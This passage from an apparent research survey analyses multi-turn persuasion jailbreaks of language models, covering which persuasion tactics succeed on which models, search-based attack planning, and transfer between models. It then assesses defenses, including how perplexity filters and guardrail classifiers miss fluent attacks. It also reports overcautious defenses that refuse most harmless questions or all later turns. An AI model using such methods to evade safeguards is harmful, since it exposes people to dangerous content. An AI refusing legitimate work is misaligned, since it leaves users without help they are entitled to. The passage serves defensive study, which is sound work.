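| Gemma 2 9B | Storytelling (47) | 1.08 | Narrative monoculture |
| Mistral 7B | Storytelling and logical appeal, with some help from commitment and relationship tactics | 1.78 | Broadly persuadable |

Storytelling and logical appeal accounted for most successes on every target. But logical appeal worked better than storytelling on Llama 3.1 8B, while the order was reversed on Qwen2.5 7B, and tailoring could exploit that difference. If the figures are taken at face value, an attacker who used storytelling on Llama instead of logical appeal would lose 15 points per message.

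Feng and colleagues interpret a success rate only if the attacker used the tactic at least 15 times. With 15 uses, the margin of error can still be about 25 points either way, so a 15-point difference needs far more uses to be convincing. The attackers never used 13 of the 40 tactics on any target. This doesn't show whether those tactics would have worked, because an attacker that has found two good tactics has little reason to try the rest.

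Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the last column are a conjecture. "Rationalist" is an odd description of a model that gave in to more than a third of the stories it received. In the experiment with Cialdini's principles, the related Llama 3 also gave in more to unity and liking than to authority, which doesn't suggest indifference to relationships. The two experiments used different versions of Llama and different kinds of messages, but a stable character should appear in both.

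The breadth column is meant to show how many different tactics can succeed against a target. It uses Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread:

H = −Σ p(c) · log₂ p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of successful conversations in which tactic c was the one that worked. Suppose storytelling accounts for half of the successes, and logical appeal and evidence for a quarter each. Then

H = 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits

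Raising 2 to the power of H gives the equivalent number of equally common tactics, here about 2.8. The number is 2.1 for Gemma (1.08 bits) and 3.4 for Mistral (1.78 bits). When Feng and colleagues allowed for chance, only Gemma's value was clearly different from the rest.

However, p(c) counts the tactics in successful attacks, so the entropy depends on which tactics the attacker used, a problem that a susceptibility profile is supposed to avoid. A model that gives in to ten tactics would score 0 bits if its attacker used only one of them. Since each target also had its own attacker, Gemma's low score could mean that Gemma resists most tactics, or that its attacker settled on storytelling early in training and stopped trying others. Training several attackers against Gemma from different random starting points would help distinguish between these explanations.

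### What training on the target is worth

Feng and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues also tested each attacker on the three models it had not trained against. The gap between an attacker trained on the target and the best of the others is a rough price for tailoring. These are the results for the 200 HarmBench goals:

| Target | PsychJail trained on it (%) | Best PsychJail attacker trained elsewhere (%) | Gap (points) | Same gap for TROJail (points) |
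|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 74.0 | 9.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.5 | 91.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 93.0 | 92.5 | 0.5 | −1.7 |

Training on the target clearly helped only with Llama 3.1 8B. PsychJail's advantage on that model was similar or larger on the other two benchmarks, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The one-point gap on Qwen2.5 7B is a difference of two goals.

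The choice of substitute model to train on mattered more than whether the attacker could train on the real target. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attackers trained on Gemma, Qwen and Mistral reached 74.0%, 70.0% and 48.0%. Training on Gemma instead of Llama lowered the result by 9.5 points, while training on Mistral lowered it by 35.5.

The attackers tailored their attacks through practice. They knew nothing about how Meta or Google had trained or deployed the models, and learned only from the models' replies during 500 rounds of training. Those conversations don't count toward the attacker's query budget in the test.

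The gaps could also be slightly too small, because every PsychJail attacker began by imitating demonstrations that included conversations with all four targets. Even the "outside" attackers therefore started with examples of the target's replies. This probably made little difference, since TROJail's gaps are similar without those demonstrations.

Attackers may have gained more from adapting to a target's replies than from training against that target. When Feng and colleagues replayed conversations that had succeeded on one target against the others, 41% to 67% worked. Live attackers succeeded 16 to 23 percentage points more often on models they had not trained against, even though their goals included some for which no successful conversation had been recorded.

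### Why some attackers transfer better

The attacker trained on Mistral 7B transferred worst to other models. Feng and colleagues argue that this is because it learned commitment and relationship tactics, which work on Mistral but rarely on the others.

Those tactics account for only 7.8% of the successes on Mistral, too few to explain the result. Neither attacker had trained on Gemma, but the Mistral-trained one succeeded there on 50.0% of HarmBench goals and the Llama-trained one on 82.5%. TROJail shows almost the same pattern, with 48.0% and 80.2%, without naming any tactics, so the profiles may be accurate but aren't needed to explain the transfer.

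Xiong and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that a hard-to-jailbreak target forces the attacker to develop methods that work more generally. An attacker trained on Mistral gets rewards for mediocre messages, so training puts less pressure on it to improve. This explanation fits the results for both programs, but the programs share the same four targets and small attacker model, so their results are hardly independent confirmation.

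Models can also share weaknesses because they process text in similar ways. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tried 10,329 single-message jailbreaks ten times each on 20 open models. They measured how similar two models were by giving both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and checking how often the same prompts were close together in both models' internal representations.

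When two models were very similar, a jailbreak's strength on one was always a good predictor of its success on the other, but when they were less similar, it was only sometimes a good predictor. Angell and colleagues then trained some models to imitate the harmless replies of others. This made the models more similar, and jailbreaks transferred better between them, which is evidence that similarity helps cause transfer and doesn't just correlate with it.

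The Llama-trained PsychJail attacker succeeded on 90.0% of HarmBench goals against Mistral, while the Mistral-trained one succeeded on 48.0% against Llama. Similarity between the two models cannot explain this gap, because it is the same in both directions, so the difficulty of the two targets has to be part of the explanation.

An attacker can also practice on many models at once. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *GPT-Red* to keep their attacker from overfitting to one target, though they worked mainly on prompt injection. They report that the attacker also succeeds against models it never trained on. If one such attacker did as well against every model as attackers trained on each model separately, there would be little value in practicing on a particular target.

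### BLUEPRINT's eighteen factors

PsychJail targeted small models that were already old when the study appeared. In *Before the Script, Set the Stage*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked six newer models with a program called BLUEPRINT. It combines 18 influence factors, which the researchers group into five families. The factors include authority, warmth, urgency and a clearly defined task.

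The program plans conversations of up to four turns by choosing which of the 18 factors to use at each turn. There are 2^72 possible plans, far too many to try, so it uses a search method that mostly tries variations of plans that have scored well. A separate part of the program generates a consistent background for the conversation, including who is asking and why. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the messages and scores the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counts as success.

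| Target | Goals achieved (of 80) | Success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 | 100.0 | 95.4–100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 100.0 | 95.4–100.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 98.8 | 93.3–99.8 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 75.0 | 64.5–83.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 58.8 | 47.8–68.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 | 42.5 | 32.3–53.4 |

Chen and colleagues report an average of 2.46 messages per goal, counting only the conversation the search finally selected. The search could try up to 24 plans per goal, and it tried about nine on average on GLM-4.7. With 24 independent tries, a 5.6% success rate per conversation would give 75% overall, so the retry argument applies fully here.

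The success rates also depend heavily on the judge's role in the search. Six language models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, later rescored 477 of the final replies, seeing only the goal and the reply. DeepSeek gave 54.1% of them a 5, although it had counted 79.2% of the goals as achieved during the attacks. Chen and colleagues warn that the two figures aren't comparable, because the judge's scores had steered the search. One likely reason for the drop is that a search that stops at the first 5 also keeps any 5 the judge gave by mistake.

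The broad ranking of the targets is more reliable, because all six judges put the same three models in the more vulnerable half. But a model's resistance to BLUEPRINT is a poor guide to its resistance to other attacks. A single-message attack that disguises requests as programming tasks did better than BLUEPRINT on one of the six models and almost always failed on another.

To look for differences in susceptibility, Chen and colleagues examined the three more resistant models. For each family of factors f and each turn k, they calculated

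Δ_k(f) = P(success | f used at turn k) − P(success | f not used at turn k)

When BLUEPRINT used one particular family early in the conversation, the eventual success rate was 13.3 points higher than otherwise on one model and 41.3 points lower on another. An attacker who carried that family over from the first model to the second might therefore do worse than one who left it out.

Removing a family from the program is a better test of its effect than observing when the program uses it. Chen and colleagues did this on GLM-4.7 and found that the program succeeded on 77.5% of goals without appeals to legitimacy and social norms, and on 75.0% with them, a difference of two goals. They suggest that such appeals can backfire. But a separate run of the full program on the same model, made to test defenses, reached only 70.0%, so two runs of the same program can differ by more than two goals.

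The removal shows that BLUEPRINT didn't need appeals to legitimacy. Such appeals may still work, since the search could use other factors in their place. Removing either of two other families lowered success by 17.5 to 18.8 points, more than the difference between the two runs of the full program.

The evidence is weak for the claim in the paper's title that the invented background amplifies persuasion. Without the background, success on GLM-4.7 fell from 75.0% to 68.8%, a drop of five goals, but the two runs of the full program differed by four goals.

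### Why the profiles do not show causes

The main limitation of both teams' profiles is that the attacker chose the tactics, so a tactic's success rate also reflects when the attacker used it and for which goals. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this by calling their profiles observational, and Chen and colleagues by describing their findings as behavioral and not causal.

A tactic's measured success rate depends heavily on the turn in which it is used. In PsychJail's results for Llama 3.1 8B, the first message achieved 67% of the goals, the second 34% of those that remained, and the third 7% of those still left. By the third turn, only the hard goals remain. If all tactics were equally good, but the attacker opened with logical appeals and saved affirmation for the third turn, logical appeals would appear to succeed 67% of the time and affirmation 7%.

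Affirmation and framing had success rates of 0% on that model, and appeals to shared values had 2%. Those tactics may be ineffective against it, or the attacker may have tried them mainly on goals that no tactic could have achieved.

BLUEPRINT's comparisons have a similar problem. On the three resistant models, the goals it eventually achieved scored 0.64 to 1.58 points higher after the first turn than the goals it didn't achieve, whichever family it had opened with. This suggests that some goals were easier than others. If the search happened to use one family more often on the easier goals, that family would look more effective than it was.

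Small samples add to the uncertainty. GPT-5.1's success rate of 58.8% comes from 80 goals and has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, which grows when the conversations are divided by factor and turn. If a family appeared in 20 of those 80 conversations, chance alone could easily produce a 25-point difference between the conversations with it and those without, so a 13-point difference would mean very little.

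Feng and colleagues propose a better experiment: pause many conversations at the same point and assign the next tactic at random. A capable model then writes the message, so that a tactic doesn't look weak because the attacker used it badly. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points takes about 96 uses of each tactic on each model. Testing 40 tactics on four models would therefore take roughly 15,000 messages, far fewer than the 126,000 conversations in the 2026 Wharton study.

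Researchers could then use the experiment for measuring the value of prior knowledge to test whether such profiles are useful, replacing the behavior policies with profiles. If attackers did as well with another model's profile as with the target's, developers could focus on the tactics that work on most models and worry less about which model an attacker has studied.

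## How models and deployments resist persuasion

A model resists persuasion if it keeps refusing a prohibited request when only the framing changes, but still adjusts its replies to true, relevant information. A compliment, for example, changes only the framing. If a user asking about a painkiller dose adds that the patient is a child, the reply should change.

A tester has to try both kinds of change. The table shows how often four imaginary models comply, in percent:

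| Model | Prohibited request, plain | Prohibited request, persuasive framing | Ambiguous request, no context | Ambiguous request, relevant true context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Persuadable | 2 | 40 | 30 | 80 |
| Resistant | 2 | 3 | 30 | 80 |

Framing has no effect on the first two models, so both would score as well as the resistant model on a test of framing alone. Ranking the models by attack success rate would put the one that refuses everything first, and only the last two columns show that it is useless to people with good reasons for asking.

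### Refusing more without resisting better

Claude's restrictions reportedly hindered researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. Digital Trends and *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) both take the case from a Wall Street Journal investigation, so they count as one source. Digital Trends doesn't say what the researchers asked, whether they explained who they were, or whether the model or a separate filter blocked them. If they explained who they were and were still blocked, Claude failed the second half of the definition.

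According to the same investigation, Cisco's researchers got potentially dangerous answers about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Claude therefore seems to have refused public health staff but given in to testers, though perhaps in different versions.

*THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows the same combination more clearly in a controlled test of SAGE, a defense that makes the model assess each request before answering it. The test measured false refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. With SAGE, Llama 3 8B refused 99.6% of these questions, up from 16.0%, yet the multi-turn attack XTeaming still achieved 17.5% of its harmful goals. A model that reacts to alarming words will refuse many harmless questions and still miss an attack that avoids those words.

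OpenAI's executives have reportedly been reluctant to make its models refuse large numbers of biology questions, because public health workers and drug researchers rely on the answers.

### Safety training on whole conversations

Staged attacks exploit safety training that concentrates on single requests. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on whole conversations instead. They first taught an attacker model four strategies: role-play, splitting a request into parts, reversing its apparent purpose, and mixtures of these. The attacker then held conversations of up to five turns with the target, and the researchers trained both models on the results. They repeated these two steps three times.

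The method gives each reply credit or blame for where it leads. Suppose that at turn two the target could either give general background or add details that make a harmful request at turn four easier to grant. Training that scores only the last reply never compares the two. MTSA has the target write two different replies at the same point, continues the conversation from each, and scores both endings for harm and helpfulness. It then adjusts the target's weights so that, as nearly as possible,

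(1/η) · [ln(π_new(r|s) / π_old(r|s)) − ln(π_new(r′|s) / π_old(r′|s))] = R(end after r) − R(end after r′)

Here s is the conversation so far, r and r′ are the two replies, and R is the score of an ending. π_old and π_new are the probabilities of a reply before and after the adjustment, and η controls how large the adjustment is. If the conversation ends better after r, r becomes more probable relative to r′.

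On Zephyr 7B, a small open model, the success rate of MTSA's own attacker fell from 74.5% to 23.5%. The target had been trained against earlier versions of that attacker, so other attacks are a better test. ActorAttack's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and RedQueen's from 57.5% to 19.5%, which are similar proportional reductions. However, these two attacks may have resembled the ones used in training, because Guo and colleagues derived their four strategies from existing multi-turn attacks.

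The cost in false refusals is unclear because the paper gives two conflicting answers. In its main results, Zephyr's false-refusal score on XSTest improves from 0.283 to 0.231, but the text reports a 5.62% increase in false refusals. Zephyr's general conversational ability barely changed. Training required about 20% more text than training on the last reply alone. (Guo and colleagues give 17%, which is the extra text as a share of the new total.)

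Both models in the study, Zephyr and Llama 2 7B, are old and small, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. Developers can also combine such training with other changes to the model, such as having it reason before answering. In Cisco's test, reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks against one Grok model.

### Filters that read one message

A company can also place a filter between the user and the model. Chen and colleagues tested three common defenses against BLUEPRINT, their program that searches for persuasive plans of up to four turns, with GLM-4.7 as the target:

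| Defense | What it does | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 70.0 |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that is very improbable according to a language model | 70.5 |
| Paraphrasing | Rewrites each message before the target receives it | 76.8 |
| Guardrail model | Blocks messages that a classifier labels unsafe | 67.5 |

These differences may be noise. BLUEPRINT's main result for GLM-4.7 without any defense was 75.0%, and all four figures fall inside the 95% interval around it. The test therefore can't show that paraphrasing helped the attacker or that the guardrail helped the defender. The number of goals per condition is also unclear. The main test used 80 goals, but neither 70.5% nor 76.8% corresponds to a whole number of goals out of 80.

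The results suggest that none of the three defenses made a large difference. The perplexity filter blocked none of BLUEPRINT's messages. It catches strings of gibberish, which score high on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is. BLUEPRINT's messages are fluent and scored between 17 and 80, far below the filter's threshold of about 175. The guardrail blocked six messages.

Chen and colleagues conclude that defenses should track how requests become more specific after a refusal and whether harmless-looking parts add up to something prohibited. They did not build or test such a defense.

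### Classifiers that read the full exchange

In a staged attack, the user's messages can stay mild while the model's replies contain the harmful material, so a classifier that reads only the user's messages has little to detect. Sheta and Masoudi gave Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, only the user's messages from the 537 jailbreak conversations in the MHJ dataset and from 2,000 real conversations with chatbots. It was slightly worse than chance at telling the two groups apart. They attribute this to the missing replies, since Meta designed the classifier to judge those as well.

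A full-exchange classifier reads the user's messages and the model's replies together. One example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, separate models that Anthropic trains on examples generated from written rules about allowed and prohibited content. A later version evaluates each reply in the context of the conversation.

A classifier that checks replies cannot judge one until the model has written at least part of it, so the company has to delay the reply or cut it off midway. Sheta and Masoudi prefer to check before the model writes anything, because someone may already have seen or copied a harmful reply by the time a classifier flags it. The risk is greater when the model controls tools, since a single reply can run code or start another action that nobody can undo. A company could check at both points, but it would have to run two classifiers and accept the false alarms of each.

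### Tracking risk across turns

THRD, the defense that Ma and colleagues built, keeps a running estimate of how dangerous a conversation has become. It works without retraining the target. At each turn, one component rates the user's new message from 1 to 5. A second reads the history for signs of escalation, and a third judges whether the model's last reply could help someone do harm. The program combines them as

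F = R + [1 − (R − 1)/4] · √(α·J_h² + β·J_r²)

R is the rating of the new message. J_h and J_r are the warnings from the history and the last reply, weighted by α and β. Each warning is zero if there is nothing to report. The term in square brackets reduces the influence of the warnings as R rises, because a message rated 5 needs no further evidence against it.

The model answers normally if F is 2 or less, answers under safety restrictions if F is between 2 and 3.5, and refuses if F is above 3.5. A message with R = 3 gets a restricted answer on its own, but if the square root comes to 2, then F = 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 4 and the model refuses. THRD also adds a penalty when the score has not fallen over three consecutive turns.

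Ma and colleagues compared THRD with SAGE and another single-message defense, PROACT, both of which they applied separately at each turn. Tempest, the second attack, explores several branches of a conversation at once. The results for HarmBench goals, in percent, were:

| Target | Defense | XTeaming success | Tempest success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 100.0 | 84.3 | 9.6 |
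| Qwen2.5 7B | PROACT | 63.5 | 2.6 | 19.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SAGE | 86.2 | 4.9 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | THRD | 4.0 | 2.1 | 12.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.7 | 84.7 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | PROACT | 47.4 | 2.4 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | SAGE | 17.5 | 6.7 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | THRD | 1.6 | 0.6 | 18.8 |

THRD was the only one of the three defenses that stopped nearly all XTeaming attacks, and it raised false refusals by just 2.8 points on each model. All three stopped nearly all Tempest attacks, so a defense can stop some multi-turn attacks without reading the conversation history.

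The false-refusal figures probably understate how much THRD hinders harmless use. Ma and colleagues tried several versions of the instructions for the component that rates messages, and report the best one. A larger problem is that XSTest consists of single prompts, so it cannot measure the effect of THRD's rule that after one refusal, the model refuses everything else in the conversation, however harmless. If THRD wrongly refused one harmless message in 200, about 10% of harmless twenty-message conversations would end in a permanent refusal (1 − 0.995^20). The rule does help against attacks, because XTeaming's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 1.6% to 5.2% without it. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may be too conservative for general use.

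On a single consumer graphics card, THRD also added about 15 seconds per turn for Qwen and 22 for Llama. Most of that time went into reading the history. Better hardware would shorten the delay, but the company would still pay for the extra computation at every turn. The attackers in these tests were not designed to defeat THRD, and Ma and colleagues expect attackers designed for that purpose to do better.

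### Detection from the model's gradients

A developer with access to a model's weights can look for signs of an attack inside the model. A detector called GradSafe does this using gradients, which show how each weight would have to change to make a given reply more likely. It computes the gradient for a compliant reply such as "Sure" and compares it with the typical gradient for harmful requests. A closer match makes the message more suspicious. GradSafe was built for single prompts, but Sheta and Masoudi applied it to whole conversations.

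The signal survived in some conversations but was unreliable, and easy test data had made it look much better than it is. When the harmless conversations were artificial ones about topics such as cooking and travel, and the windows covered three user messages, a randomly chosen attack scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation 98% of the time. With real conversations, this fell to 76%, compared with 50% for guessing. The artificial conversations were also shorter than the attacks, which made them easier to tell apart.

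An alarm threshold chosen on the artificial conversations wrongly flagged 9% of them, but it flagged more than 90% of the real ones. The real conversations included some jailbreak attempts, so a few of those alarms may have been justified, but not enough to explain a rate above 90%. The detector also performed much worse on a different family of attacks and on a second model.

Even the best setting would be hard to use. When Sheta and Masoudi allowed the detector to flag 10% of the real conversations, it caught 51% of the attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, the detector would catch about 510 attacks in a million conversations and raise about 99,900 false alarms. Only about one flagged conversation in 200 would be an attack. The company could use the flags to choose which conversations to check more carefully, but it couldn't reasonably refuse or ban people because of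 them.

### Checking permission outside the model

A model often cannot tell from the transcript alone whether a user who claims to have permission really has it. The company running the model may be able to check by other means. It could ask a user who claims to control a website to place a code on the site, and a hospital or public health agency could vouch for its staff in advance. The software would then tell the model what it had verified, and the model would give the user's unsupported claims no weight. Such checks would directly address the false claims of permission in the Talos logs.

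Such checks could also reduce false refusals. A CDC researcher with a verified account would not have to persuade the model to help during an outbreak. But verification takes time and favors people backed by institutions, so an independent security researcher or a doctor at a small clinic might still face the stricter rules. A criminal could also steal or rent a verified account. The tests of MTSA, THRD and BLUEPRINT all concern defenses that work on text, so they don't measure how much a permission check would help.

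Knowing who someone is doesn't always reveal what they intend. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* says one of them wanted help with a grant proposal for modifying the chikungunya virus to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη και βιολογικά όπλα*, a Greek news report, adds that the work was to take place at a military research institute. The same research can serve vaccine development, and Anthropic could not determine its ultimate purpose. A check might have confirmed that the applicant was a virologist without showing what the research was for.

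### Limits on accounts

An attacker can evade any defense that starts fresh with each conversation by opening a new chat after every refusal. Account-level limits address this by counting refusals or warnings across conversations, then slowing down or banning the account. OpenAI has banned accounts for this kind of use. Hundreds of people reportedly began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after an upgrade in the summer of 2025. Experts who later examined some of the conversations judged parts of the information dangerously accurate.

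Banning an account makes it harder for an attacker to start over, but it doesn't make any single attempt less likely to work. If an attack succeeds in 5% of conversations and the company closes an account after three failures, the attacker needs 20 conversations on average, and therefore about seven accounts. Seven accounts are easy to get if each requires only an email address, but much harder if each requires a different verified identity.

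The limits can also affect honest people, especially those who use the model often. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of a biologist's conversations, the biologist has about an 8% chance of getting at least three flags in 100 conversations. Counting flags as a share of all conversations would be fairer, but an attacker could then lower the share by adding harmless conversations.

McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that the company described five cases in which users had evaded its regional restrictions and obscured the purpose of their biology research. One researcher connected from an unsupported region through rented computers in the United States, using an automatically generated account. In another case, the requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, so one account did not correspond to one person.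 Leaving a shared account open lets the offender continue, but banning it can cut off people who did nothing wrong.

The attempts to hide gave Anthropic evidence beyond the requests themselves. Anthropic couldn't tell what the research was for, but it acted because the research was both sensitive and concealed. An attacker can't easily explain away this kind of evidence in conversation, because a persuasive message doesn't change where an account came from.

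### Should a defense judge the conversation or the message?

The strongest evidence for judging the whole conversation comes from tests of variations of THRD. When Ma and colleagues removed the component that reads the history, XTeaming's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose from 1.6% to 26.1%. They also point out that THRD first refused at turn two or later in more than 70% of attacks, but this is weaker evidence because the message at turn two may have been harmful enough to recognize by itself.

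However, removing the component that rates the current message weakened the defense almost as much, raising the attack success rate to 25.4%. The message and the conversation evidently provide different information, and removing either component let about a quarter of these attacks succeed.

Giving a detector more text can make it worse. On Llama 3.1 8B, GradSafe did best when it scored each user message separately and took the highest score. It reached 0.81 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing, compared with 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. Sheta and Masoudi suggest that the harmless messages mask the suspicious ones. Scoring the messages together worked better on a Qwen model, but no setting did much better than guessing. THRD avoids scoring everything together by rating the message and the history separately before combining them. Its advantage may depend on that design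 as much as on the amount of text it reads.

Longer conversations also give a defense more chances to raise false alarms, and some kinds of honest work look like escalation. A nurse and an attacker may both begin with general questions about a drug and end with a question about overdoses. A defense trained to notice this progression needs other information to tell them apart, such as what the replies would enable or whether someone has verified the nurse's job.

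The loss of privacy depends on what the company does with the conversation. The model already receives the whole transcript, so an automatic check that reads it and immediately discards it reveals little more. The intrusion grows if the company stores flagged conversations or lets people read them, as when experts examined the ChatGPT conversations about poisons. False alarms add to the intrusion, since most of the people whose conversations a reviewer reads may have done nothing wrong.

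A defense that judges one conversation at a time also misses an attack split across several chats, each of which may be harmless by itself. According to Newsbeast, Anthropic argues that checks have to consider how people use the tools in actual scientific work as well as particular requests. To do that, a company has to connect conversations over weeks or months, which means keeping records of many people who will never attack anything. It can still lose track of an attacker who uses several unconnected accounts or takes some of the tasks to another company's model.
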